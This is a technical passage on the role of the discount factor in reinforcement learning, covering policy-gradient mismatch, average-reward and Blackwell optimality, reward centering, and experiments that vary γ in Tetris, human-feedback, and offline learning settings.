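expected value of Σₜ γ^t Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected discounted return after taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in the policy's parameters that makes the action more probable. Algorithms usually replace Q with the advantage, which reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value.

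The discount enters this formula twice. Q discounts each reward by its distance from the action, and the factor γ^t discounts the whole contribution of step t by its distance from the start of the episode. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.37 at step 100 and about 0.00004 at step 1,000. Steps late in a long episode therefore contribute almost nothing to the true gradient.

Weighting policy gradient updates by γ^t is a poor match for how practitioners evaluate agents. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) points out that many simulated robot tasks use γ = 0.99, with an effective horizon of 100 steps, but score the robot on 1,000 steps. Practitioners therefore drop the factor γ^t and keep the discounted critic. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and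 found that all eight leave out an explicit γ^t weight. Only one of the eight papers that introduced the algorithms mentions this departure from the theory, and two make false claims about which gradient their algorithms follow.

Dropping γ^t gives every step the same weight, but it doesn't make the agent patient. Suppose that at step 1,000 the agent reaches a fork where going left gives a reward of 1 now and going right gives 3 in 50 steps. The true gradient would give this choice almost no weight. The usual update, which drops γ^t, gives it full weight, but the critic still estimates the value of going right as 3γ^50. With γ = 0.97 that is about 0.65, so the agent still learns to go left.

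### An update that need not be the gradient of anything

For several years, researchers had not settled whether the usual update was the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas showed that it need not be the gradient of any function.

In the example, the agent makes two decisions. It first continues with probability p or ends the episode. If it continues, it takes a reward of 1 with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected undiscounted return is pq, and its discounted return is γpq because the reward arrives one step after the start. The true discounted gradient applies the factor γ to both decisions, and the true undiscounted gradient applies it to neither. The usual update applies it only to the first decision, because the reward comes immediately after the second.

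Nota and Thomas prove by comparing second derivatives that no function has this update as its gradient, but adding up the update along two routes also shows this. If the update were a function's gradient, adding it up along any route between two policies would give the same total, equal to the function's rise between them. When p and q increase from 0 to 1 one at a time, the first increase adds nothing, because the other is still 0. The second adds 1 if q increases last, but only γ if p does. With γ = 0.9, the function would have to rise by both 1 and 0.9 between the same two policies, which is impossible.

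The conflict doesn't occur in every environment. If every episode lasts a single step, for example, γ^t is always 1, so dropping it changes nothing. An update that isn't a gradient can still lead to good policies, but Nota and Thomas found a case where this one leads to the worst possible policy.

In that case, γ is 0 and the agent has to use the same probabilities for its two actions in every state. At the first decision, action A gives +1 and action B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 followed by +100, and B gives +2 followed by −100. With γ = 0, the critic's estimates leave out the later rewards of +100 and −100, so they put A 2 points above B at the first decision and 4 points below it at the second. The usual update gives both decisions equal weight, so it steadily makes B more likely. But always choosing B is the worst policy under both the discounted objective, which at γ = 0 counts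 only the first reward, and the undiscounted objective. It scores −1 and −99 respectively, while always choosing A scores +1 and +99. The true discounted gradient gives the second decision no weight, so following it would have led the agent to A.

The example depends on the two states sharing a policy, since an agent with separate probabilities for each state could choose A first and B second. Nota and Thomas argue that sharing is common in practice, because neural networks treat similar states alike and agents often can't tell states apart. They also say that similar examples exist for discount factors such as 0.99 when the task is long enough. However, their theorem applies only to the exact expected update for the current policy, not to complete algorithms that reuse old data or add other terms to the objective. They acknowledge that these methods have been effective in practice for reasons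 that remain unclear.

### How close the update comes to maximizing total reward

The usual policy gradient update may be a reasonable approximation to the gradient of total reward even if it doesn't follow the gradient of the discounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that the update equals the undiscounted gradient minus an error whose size is at most a constant times 1−γ.

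In the example with two decisions, the undiscounted gradient credits the first decision with the full value of reaching the second, while the usual update credits it with γ times that value. With γ = 0.99, the credit is 1% too small. The error can be much larger in a longer task. At the same γ, a reward 300 steps after an action contributes only about 5% of its value to the action's score, although it contributes fully to total reward. Nota's bound is consistent with this because its constant can grow with the number of states and the length of the episode. A γ close to 1 therefore does not guarantee a small error in every task.

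Nota also proves that an algorithm can remove the error by raising γ toward 1 during training. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and 1−γ shrinks at least in proportion to it, the algorithm regains the standard guarantee of approaching a point where the gradient of the undiscounted objective is zero. Nota acknowledges that the proof assumes exact values and a smoothness condition that neural networks rarely meet.

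Tang and colleagues describe the same relationship in another way, by showing that total reward is a weighted sum of the discounted values of the states the agent visits. The policy affects this sum by changing how valuable each state is and which states the agent reaches. The usual update accounts for the changes in value but treats the distribution of visited states as fixed, so it is only a partial gradient of total reward. This also explains the failure in the example where B wins, because the missing part of the gradient contains all the credit for reaching the later 100 points. Strictly, the result requires episodes to end in a terminal state. Many benchmarks instead stop episodes after a fixed number of steps, and the result then requires that the agent can observe the time.

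Raising γ would leave out less of the later reward, but it brings back the noise that a lower γ reduces. Tang and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, and scored them on undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 generally made the scores worse, even though 0.999 gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, the same length as the evaluation. They did better by keeping γ at 0.99 and adding a correction that uses the critic's values for later states to estimate part of what a longer horizon would add. The correction worked best with a weight of only 0.01. With five runs per task, this is modest evidence for their particular method, but the discount closest to the designers' objective was not the best one for training in these experiments.

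### Why the mismatch helps

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) used experiments to investigate why the usual update works. They treated the critic's discount and the γ^t weight in the policy update as separate settings and ran experiments for two goals, total reward and discounted return. For total reward, omitting γ^t is correct and the critic's discount causes the bias. For discounted return, the critic's discount is correct and omitting γ^t causes the bias.

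"A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms" used PPO to train simulated robots to maximize total undiscounted reward, with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The learning rate was tuned separately for each discount, and each experiment was repeated 30 times. The best discount was always below 1, and using 1 usually reduced performance. An obvious explanation is that a higher discount increases variance, but the paper suggests that a long horizon may also make it harder for the critic's neural network to learn useful features.

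To test this, they first gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next from each state, which should reduce noise. With a discount of 0.99, the extra samples generally did no harm. With a discount of 1, they significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks. The samples included states on which the critic had not trained, so the drop suggests that a critic with a discount of 1 makes worse predictions about unfamiliar states.

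Zhang and colleagues next replaced the discount with a fixed horizon. The critic predicted the undiscounted sum of the next H rewards, so they could vary the horizon without shrinking the noise at each step. When the network learned only predictions up to the chosen horizon, the best H was usually shorter than the full episode. But when it learned predictions for every horizon up to 1,024 steps, regardless of which one the policy used, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. A shorter horizon therefore seems to help because it gives the network an easier set of predictions to learn. They conclude that a discounted critic trades bias against both variance and the difficulty of learning features, though they do not claim that this difficulty always rises with γ.

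One experiment compared ordinary PPO with a version that restores the γ^t weight. Both were scored on discounted return, for which the weight is theoretically correct. Ordinary PPO still did better in 8 of 12 tasks, each a combination of a simulated robot and a discount factor, probably because the weight makes an algorithm discard most of what it could learn from the later part of an episode. In a third version, the later steps could train the network's shared layers but could not directly change how the agent acted. This version beat the weighted one in all 8 tasks where ordinary PPO had done better, and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them, which suggests that the later steps help mainly by teaching the network useful features.

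Zhang and colleagues then changed the environments so that learning from later steps would do harm. They reversed the sign of every reward after γ^t fell below 0.05, which would be step 299 for γ = 0.99. Rewards that late have little effect on the discounted return, so an algorithm that maximized it would have largely ignored the reversal. The agent could also observe the time, so in principle it could learn to behave differently before and after the change. Ordinary PPO now did much worse than both of the other versions in 10 of the 12 tasks. It gave the late steps as much weight as the early ones, and what it learned from them interfered with the behavior that determined its score.

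## Average-reward and Blackwell-optimal objectives

In a continuing task, designers who don't want to discount usually compare policies by their average reward, which is the long-run reward per step:

r̄ = limit of (expected sum of the first n rewards)/n as n grows

For example, suppose an agent at a junction can take either of two loops, each of which returns it to the junction after two steps. The early loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second. The late loop gives 0 and then 2. The average reward per step is 0.5 if the agent always takes the early loop and 1 if it always takes the late loop.

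Under discounting, the return from the junction is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²) for the early loop and 2γ + 2γ³ + … = 2γ/(1−γ²) for the late loop, so the late loop is better exactly when γ is above 0.5.

| γ | Early loop | Late loop | Early loop × (1−γ) | Late loop × (1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 | 0.526 | 0.947 |
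| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99.50 | 0.503 | 0.995 |

Multiplying a discounted return by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. As γ approaches 1, the weights become more equal and the result approaches the average reward.

### Differential values

A learning algorithm also has to estimate which states are better than others. The average reward doesn't help with this here, because the agent gets the same average wherever on a loop it starts. Average-reward methods therefore use the differential value of a state, which is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average from each one:

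ṽ(s) = expected value of (rₜ − r̄) + (rₜ₊₁ − r̄) + (rₜ₊₂ − r̄) + …

Like the discounted value, it obeys a one-step recursion, in which subtracting r̄ takes the place of multiplying by γ:

ṽ(s) = expected value of r − r̄ + ṽ(next state)

For an agent that always takes the late loop, the rewards starting from the junction, minus the average reward, are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. Their running total alternates between −1 and 0, so by convention the junction's differential value is the average of the two, −0.5. The state halfway round the loop has a differential value of +0.5, because the agent there is about to collect 2. The recursion holds at the junction, since 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

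If the agent takes the early loop once and then returns to the late loop, it collects 1 over two steps instead of the usual 2. The value of that choice is −1.5, which is 1 lower than the value of staying with the late loop.

### Blackwell optimality

Anything that happens only a finite number of times has no effect on average reward. Suppose the agent starts in a room that it will never revisit. The room has two doors to the junction, and one of them gives a bonus of 10. The agent can reach an average reward of 1 through either door, so if it cares only about average reward, it has no reason to choose the door with the bonus.

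David Blackwell proposed a stricter criterion in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximizes the discounted return from every state for all discount factors above some threshold below 1. The door with the bonus raises the return by 10 whatever γ is, so a Blackwell-optimal policy takes the bonus and then the late loop. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that Blackwell-optimal policies always maximize average reward, but policies that maximize average reward are not always Blackwell optimal.

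A bonus does not outweigh a permanent loss under this criterion. If the door that pays 10 led to a place with only the early loop, the agent would give up 0.5 per step forever by using it. An agent following a Blackwell-optimal policy would not use the door, but an agent with γ = 0.9 would. A discounting agent would refuse only if γ were above about 0.955, or above about 0.9995 if the bonus were 1,000.

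A series of criteria lies between average reward and Blackwell optimality, each breaking ties left by the one before. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) trace the series to Arthur Veinott in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*. Average reward comes first, and the next criterion, bias optimality, also counts one-time gains like the bonus. Suppose one door gives a reward of 10 immediately, another gives the same reward a step later, and both lead to the junction in the same number of steps. The doors are equal under bias optimality, but a Blackwell-optimal policy chooses the earlier reward because 10 is more than 10γ for every γ below 1. Blackwell optimality therefore still includes a slight preference for sooner rewards.

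A Blackwell-optimal policy exists in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the standard proof. For a fixed policy, the discounted value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies that pick one fixed action per state, their ranking stops changing once γ is above some value below 1. For the two loops, the difference is (2γ−1)/(1−γ²), which is zero only at γ = 0.5.

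In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Pitera and Stettner (2026) also conclude that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. They warn that Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist when there are infinitely many states. For example, suppose an agent that waits k steps can then collect k/(k+1) per step forever. With γ = 0.99 it should wait about 9 steps and with γ = 0.9999 about 99, so no policy is best for every γ close to 1.

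Even with few states, the best choice can switch back and forth as γ rises. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent can take a reward of 1 now, or take a path that gives 6 after one step and −8 after two. The path's discounted return is 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, so an agent that takes the 1 could be very impatient or very patient.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

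Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. An upper bound on this threshold is enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy, by solving a discounted problem with γ set to that bound. This avoids some difficulties of optimizing average reward directly. Many recent average-reward algorithms rely on assumptions about how the states connect, and some of these are hard to check. Average reward can also jump when a policy changes only slightly. For example, an agent on the early loop might be able to move permanently to the late loop. If it leaves with a probability of one in a billion on each round, its long-run average reward is 1, but if it never leaves, the average is 0.5.

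Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper limit on the threshold from the fact that the threshold is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Number theory limits how close to 1 such a root can be without equaling 1. Their limit depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the transition probabilities. It holds for every finite environment with rational rewards and probabilities, but it is extremely loose. For the two loops, which have three states and rewards of at most 2, it gives γ = 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, an effective horizon of about 750 quadrillion steps, while the true threshold is 0.5, an effective horizon of 2 steps.

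Later work has reduced this gap a lot. The formula from Gaubert and colleagues for deterministic environments gives an effective horizon of 960 steps for the two loops. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, lower this to 49 steps, or γ of about 0.98. They do this partly by showing that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. But the effective horizon from their general formula still grows exponentially with the number of states, and exceeds 10³⁰ steps with 100 states and the same rewards.

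Better proofs can't remove this growth entirely, because some environments have extreme thresholds. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of them. In one case, an agent can do nothing and receive nothing forever, or take a reward of −1 to attempt to win 20 coin flips in a row. If it loses a flip, it has to start again, and if it wins them all, it receives 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, so trying is worthwhile only if the discounted value of winning is more than about a million, which requires γ above about 0.999999. An agent that maximizes its return with γ = 0.9999 would never try, and its average reward would be 0 when it could have been 1.

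Such a high γ makes learning difficult. Gaubert and colleagues report that, when the environment is unknown, the complexity of standard methods grows roughly with the cube of the effective horizon. For the coin flips, that cube would be around 10¹⁸. An algorithm can handle a γ very close to 1 more efficiently if the environment is fully known, but a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities needed even to calculate the limit.

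These are worst cases, and extreme thresholds may be rare in some kinds of environment. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) shows that, after small random changes to the rewards of games without chance, an algorithm that repeatedly restarts with a higher γ finds optimal strategies in a reasonable expected time. The result does not cover environments with chance, and small changes to the rewards would hardly help with the coin flips, where the difficulty comes from the probabilities.

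### When γ drops out of the ranking

Discounted values can also rank policies by average reward at any γ, if we average them over the right states. Suppose an agent has followed a policy for a long time and we look at it at a random moment. The probability of finding it in each state is the policy's long-run distribution. One step later the probabilities are the same, so the expected reward at every step from then on is r̄. The expected discounted return from that moment is

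r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1−γ)

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto present this identity in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies depends only on average reward.

With γ = 0.4, for example, the late loop is worth 0.95 from the junction and 2.38 from the halfway point. An agent that always takes this loop spends half its time in each state, so the average value is 1.67, which equals 1/(1−0.4). The early loop is worth 1.19 from the junction and 0.48 from its halfway point, which average 0.83. The late loop therefore has twice the average value, although it is worth less from the junction.

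Not every discounted algorithm maximizes average reward. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. At the junction, such an algorithm with γ = 0.4 takes the early loop because its discounted value is 1.19, compared with 0.95 for the late loop. This comparison leaves out how the choice affects which states the agent will occupy in the long run. For these algorithms, changing γ changes the problem they solve. An algorithm that maximized the long-run average of the discounted values would take the late loop at any γ, and γ would affect only how well it learned.

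### Whether discounted control is an optimization problem

Naik and colleagues also make the stronger claim in their title, that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimization problem. An optimization problem needs an objective that gives each candidate solution a single score. The usual definition of an optimal policy under discounting has no such score and instead requires the policy's value to be at least as high as every other policy's in every state.

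When the agent can store a separate table entry for each state, some policy always meets this requirement. But large problems need function approximation, in which a neural network or other formula with limited parameters represents the policy. The formula can't represent every policy, and possibly none of those it can represent is best in every state.

For example, suppose an agent alternates between a red room and a blue room that its network can't distinguish, so it has to behave the same way in both. Going left gives a reward of 3 in the red room and 0 in the blue room, while going right gives 0 in the red room and 2 in the blue room. The values with γ = 0.5 are as follows.

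| Policy | Value from the red room | Value from the blue room | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

The left policy is better from the red room and the right policy is better from the blue room, so neither is optimal by the usual definition. Choosing at random between left and right isn't optimal either. Average reward gives each policy one score and ranks left above right.

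However, designers can also get a single score under discounting by specifying where the agent starts. If it always starts in the red room, going left scores 4 and going right scores 1.33. If the start is random, the score is the average over the possible starts. This objective is well defined with or without function approximation, and its true gradient contains the γ^t weight that most policy gradient algorithms omit.

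Naik and colleagues reject this objective as unsuitable for continuing tasks because it gives most of the weight to the beginning of the agent's life, and the agent may never return to the states where it started. They argue that weighting states by how often the agent visits them makes more sense, but the objective then no longer depends on γ and becomes average reward. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to average reward.

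The argument seems right about the usual definition but too strong as a claim about all discounted reinforcement learning. Discounted return from a fixed start state is a poor objective for a router that should work equally well every day for years. But it could be the right one for an investor who values early income more, or for a task that might stop at any moment. The choice of objective depends on what the designers want, and function approximation doesn't settle it.

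### Learning an average and subtracting it

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state. In 2021, Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton introduced an average-reward version called differential Q-learning. After each step it computes the error

δ = r − r̄ + (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)

where r̄ is now the algorithm's running estimate of the best policy's average reward. It then raises Q(s, a) by a small multiple of δ and raises r̄ by another small multiple of δ.

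The algorithm could instead estimate r̄ by averaging the rewards it has received, but exploration would distort the estimate. If the agent chose between the two loops at random while learning, its rewards would average 0.75, although the best policy averages 1. Now suppose r̄ is 1 and the action values are the correct differential values for the late loop. Then δ is zero on every step of both loops, so r̄ stays at 1 however often the agent takes the early loop. If r̄ were 0.75 with the same action values, δ would be 0.25 on every step and would raise r̄.

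In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to discounted algorithms. They subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward but keep γ in the update. With γ = 1, their version of Q-learning has the same update as differential Q-learning.

Centering helps because a discounted value consists mostly of a constant when γ is high:

discounted value = r̄/(1−γ) + differential value + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

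On the late loop with γ = 0.99, the junction is worth 99.5 and the halfway point 100.5. The algorithm has to learn that both are near 100 before it can reliably detect the difference of 1. With γ = 0.999, the two values are 999.5 and 1,000.5. Centering removes the constant they share and leaves values close to −0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

In one queueing experiment, whenever a server was free, the agent accepted or rejected a job with a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Ordinary Q-learning did worse at high discount factors, but with centering, performance kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of settings. The table gives the typical size of the values each version learned.

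| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

Without centering, the last value should be roughly ten times the one above it, but it is only about five times. This suggests the algorithm was still learning the constant when training ended.

*Reward Centering* reports similar results for a puck that has to reach moving targets and for a pendulum controlled by a neural network. In both tasks, performance without centering rose and then fell as γ increased, while performance with centering did not fall. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, but it made ordinary Q-learning behave very differently. Centering made the algorithms insensitive to this change.

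### Results with deep learning, and why discounting remains the default

Larger experiments have given less clear results. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested five widely used algorithms on continuing versions of simulated robot tasks and Atari games. All five did poorly with high discount factors. Centering improved every algorithm on many of the tasks. Long-run performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less sharply than without centering. The constant that centering removes from the values therefore explains only part of the difficulty with high discount factors. Wan and colleagues conclude that γ is still worth tuning when rewards are centered.

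A continuing task can also be hard for reasons unrelated to γ. In five robot tasks without resets, adding occasional random resets generally helped the algorithms learn better policies. A simulated humanoid learning to stand got stuck in low positions, and resets let it try again. A simulated swimmer kept turning in one direction, so its recorded angle kept reaching values that had not appeared in training. Limiting the recorded angle to one full turn greatly improved the performance of three of the four algorithms. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) also combines centering with separate measures to improve exploration without resets.

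The choice between an episodic and a continuing objective changed what agents learned. In some tasks, Wan and colleagues kept the resets that follow a fall but applied a penalty for each one and counted the rewards that came afterward. Compared with agents trained on the episodic versions, agents trained this way learned behavior that earned more reward but led to more frequent resets.

Several deep learning algorithms maximize average reward directly. Wan and colleagues cite four papers from 2021 to 2024 that introduced such algorithms and reported improvements over discounted versions on continuing robot tasks. But discounting is still the most common approach, for good practical reasons. Many standard benchmarks are episodic, and their objective is not a long-run average. Centering, which subtracts the average reward from each reward, can change an episodic problem. If an agent loses 1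 point per step until it reaches a goal, centering turns every reward into 0 and removes its incentive to reach the goal quickly. Discounted methods also have well-understood guarantees that don't depend on how the states connect, and lowering γ is an easy way to reduce noise. In continuing tasks, centering lets engineers keep these methods and gain some of the benefits of average reward.

### What the choice of objective leaves open

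These criteria specify what the designers are asking for, but not what a trained agent wants. At the junction, perfect training with γ = 0.6 and perfect training on average reward both produce an agent that always takes the late loop. That policy is Blackwell optimal, but it could be just a habit, like going left at the fork.

Suppose the designers lengthen the late loop so that it pays 0, 0 and then 2. Its average reward is still higher than the early loop's, at 0.67 against 0.5, but with γ = 0.6 its discounted return from the junction is only 0.92, against 1.56 for the early loop. If the designers retrained both agents, the discounted algorithm would favor the early loop and the average-reward algorithm would favor the late one. Without retraining, each agent's behavior depends on what it learned the first time and how it generalizes to the longer loop, so the objectives alone don't determine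 it.

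## Experiments that vary the discount factor and score without it

If a lower γ helps because it makes learning easier, researchers should see the benefit when they train an agent with several discount factors and score every version the same way. They have run such experiments since at least 2008. The best γ depends on things like the amount of data and the quality of the sensors, as we would expect of a setting to tune. But researchers can't tell from the scores what the agents want, because agents with different goals can earn the same score, like the three that went left at the fork.

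### Tetris with a horizon of a few moves

In Tetris, a player drops pieces onto a board ten squares wide and tries to complete horizontal lines. A line counts the same whenever the player completes it, so the game's natural discount factor is 1. Petrik and Scherrer trained Tetris players with six discount factors from 0.8 to 1 in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008). Their method repeatedly applies the one-step recursion for values and approximates the results using a standard set of board features. They ran the training ten times for each discount factor and scored the players by the average number of lines they completed over 100 games.

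With γ = 1, the players removed about 4,000 lines per game. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, they removed a little over 20,000. The best earlier results from similar methods were around 6,000. These lower discount factors have an effective horizon of six to eight moves. Each piece has four squares, so filling a line takes 2.5 moves on average, and a game of 20,000 lines lasts about 50,000 moves.

Petrik and Scherrer considered two explanations. The first uses worst-case bounds on the same kind of trade-off that Jiang and colleagues later studied. In one example with an evaluation discount of 0.9, the bound on the total error is smallest when γ is about 0.8. But Petrik and Scherrer found that these bounds can be very loose, up to 1,000 times the true error at a discount factor of 0.999, so the bounds don't fully explain the improvement.

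Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. A player completes a line only every few moves, but the approximation adds error at every move. Lowering γ therefore tends to remove more error than useful information about rewards. This explanation is more convincing, though it still rests on bounds and one game. Petrik and Scherrer recommend using the theory to guess whether a lower γ will help and then searching for the best value.

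### Learning from a trainer's approval

A low γ can also help when the sum of the rewards doesn't match the goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) studied agents that learn from a person who presses one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. The agent learns to predict this feedback and chooses actions that maximize the discounted sum of its predictions. Knox and Stone scored the agents on how quickly they reached the goal the trainer was trying to teach.

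In their first experiment, they used feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. They built a model of each person's feedback and trained new agents on it with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Performance fell as γ rose. With γ = 0.99, the agents for 18 of the 19 trainers never reached the goal within the 400-step limit, and with γ = 1, the agents for all 19 failed. Yet the failing agents generally collected more reward per episode, as predicted by the feedback models, than the successful ones.

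Knox and Stone attribute this to what they call positive circuits. People tend to give more positive feedback than negative, as 45 of 46 trainers had done in earlier experiments. An agent can therefore often find a loop, such as walking in a circle, that earns a positive reward each time around. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops earning rewards. If the loop earns 0.5 per step on average, it is worth about 50 with γ = 0.99, which may be more than any path to the goal. With γ = 1 its value is infinite, which is more than any reward for reaching the goal.

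The 19 people had taught agents with γ = 0 and may have adapted their feedback to those agents, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained agents that used one of five discount factors from the start. The task was a small grid world in which the shortest path to the goal took 19 steps. Success again fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 1. The number of trainers who got their agent to the goal all five times differed clearly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and less clearly between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). With seven to ten people in each group, Knox and Stone could not distinguish γ = 0 from γ = 0.7. The feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit.

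The agents with γ = 0 chose each action for its immediate reward but still reached a goal 19 steps away, because the trainers did the planning and rewarded steps in the right direction. Knox and Stone point out the disadvantage that this feedback teaches the agent a policy but not the purpose behind it. An agent that had learned the goal itself could look for another route if something blocked the usual path.

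### Two ways a low discount factor can fail

Lowering γ often makes agents perform worse. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, separated two possible causes. The best policy for the discounted return may get a poor score, or the agent may fail to find that policy.

To study the first cause, they calculated the best policy for each γ in several small tasks and scored it by its undiscounted reward over 12 steps. The agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. In one task, it had to accept a small loss to reach a large reward later, so high discount factors scored better. In another, an agent with a high γ took a long route to a large object first and ran out of time before collecting a smaller one. With a low γ, it went to the smaller object first and collected both. In a third task, where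 wind could blow the agent into a bad object, an intermediate γ was best. No learning errors affected these results, so the best γ can be high, low or intermediate even with perfect training.

They studied the second cause with a row of 50 states that had rewards only at the two ends. Moving left was the best policy for every γ, so any failure had to come from learning. The agent scored 1 if it chose left in every state and 0 otherwise. When it stored a separate value for each state, it did well with every γ. When neighboring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold, which was higher when more states shared parameters.

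Van Seijen and colleagues found evidence against the common explanation that a low γ hurts performance by making the action gap too small. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. When they multiplied all the rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger, performance hardly changed. Adding 100 to all the values, which makes the gaps much smaller relative to the values, also made no significant difference.

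They propose instead that the trouble comes from the action gap varying in size across states. For example, suppose every move succeeds and only the left end gives a reward. Moving 40 steps away from the reward multiplies the action gap by γ^40, which is about 0.67 for γ = 0.99, 0.015 for γ = 0.9 and one trillionth for γ = 0.5. An agent that shares parameters across states can fit the large gaps near the reward and still choose wrongly far away, where a tiny error is enough to reverse the order of the two actions.

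They solve this by learning the logarithm of each value. In this example, moving left is worth 1/γ² times as much as moving right in every state between the ends, so the gap between their logarithms is the same in all of those states. With γ = 0.5, it is about 1.39. The full method adds a small constant to each value first, because zero has no logarithm. It also does part of the averaging on the ordinary scale, because averaging logarithms underestimates the average of a random reward. If a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01, its average is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 0.1.

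Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the method converges under standard assumptions and report that it performs much better at low discount factors than earlier methods. This supports their explanation, and it means that an agent with a low γ may score badly because it failed to learn a policy that would have scored well, rather than because it is shortsighted.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

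In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded data and can't try out actions to check its estimates. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared the usual γ of 0.99 with lower values on D4RL, a standard benchmark whose scores run roughly from 0 to 100. The researchers started with 50 recordings of a simulated robot behaving moderately well and added up to 100 of random behavior. The table gives results for TD3+BC, an algorithm that also penalizes the agent for departing from the recorded actions.

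| Simulated robot | Random recordings added | Score with γ = 0.99 | Score with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

With clean data, the lower γ reduced the walker's score by about ten points. With 100 random recordings, it prevented an almost complete failure in the walker and the hopper, but made little difference to the half-cheetah. Each score is an average of only three runs, though the largest differences are far bigger than the variation between runs. Hu and colleagues also varied the number of good recordings while keeping the 100 random ones, and searched for the best γ between 0.89 and 0.99. The best value rose as they added data, as Jiang and colleagues had found for planning with an estimated model.

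The effect could be even larger in an algorithm with no penalty for departing from the data. On a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1. On a task where the hand opens a door, lowering γ to 0.9 raised the score from 2.2 to 106.4. On a third task, moving an object to a new place, the score stayed below 1 with either discount factor.

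Hu and colleagues explain these results partly by showing that a lower γ makes an agent more pessimistic. Using γ = 0.95 leads to the same policy as using γ = 0.99 and assuming about a 4% chance at each step that the environment will move the agent to the worst possible state. Some pessimism is useful in offline learning because the agent can badly overestimate actions that the data don't cover. But a lower γ applies the same pessimism to every action, including those the data cover well, and Hu and colleagues think this is why it does not match the best specialized methods. They also found that the best γ was higher when the algorithm already had a stronger penalty for departing from the data.

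### Noise, rewards and mixed results

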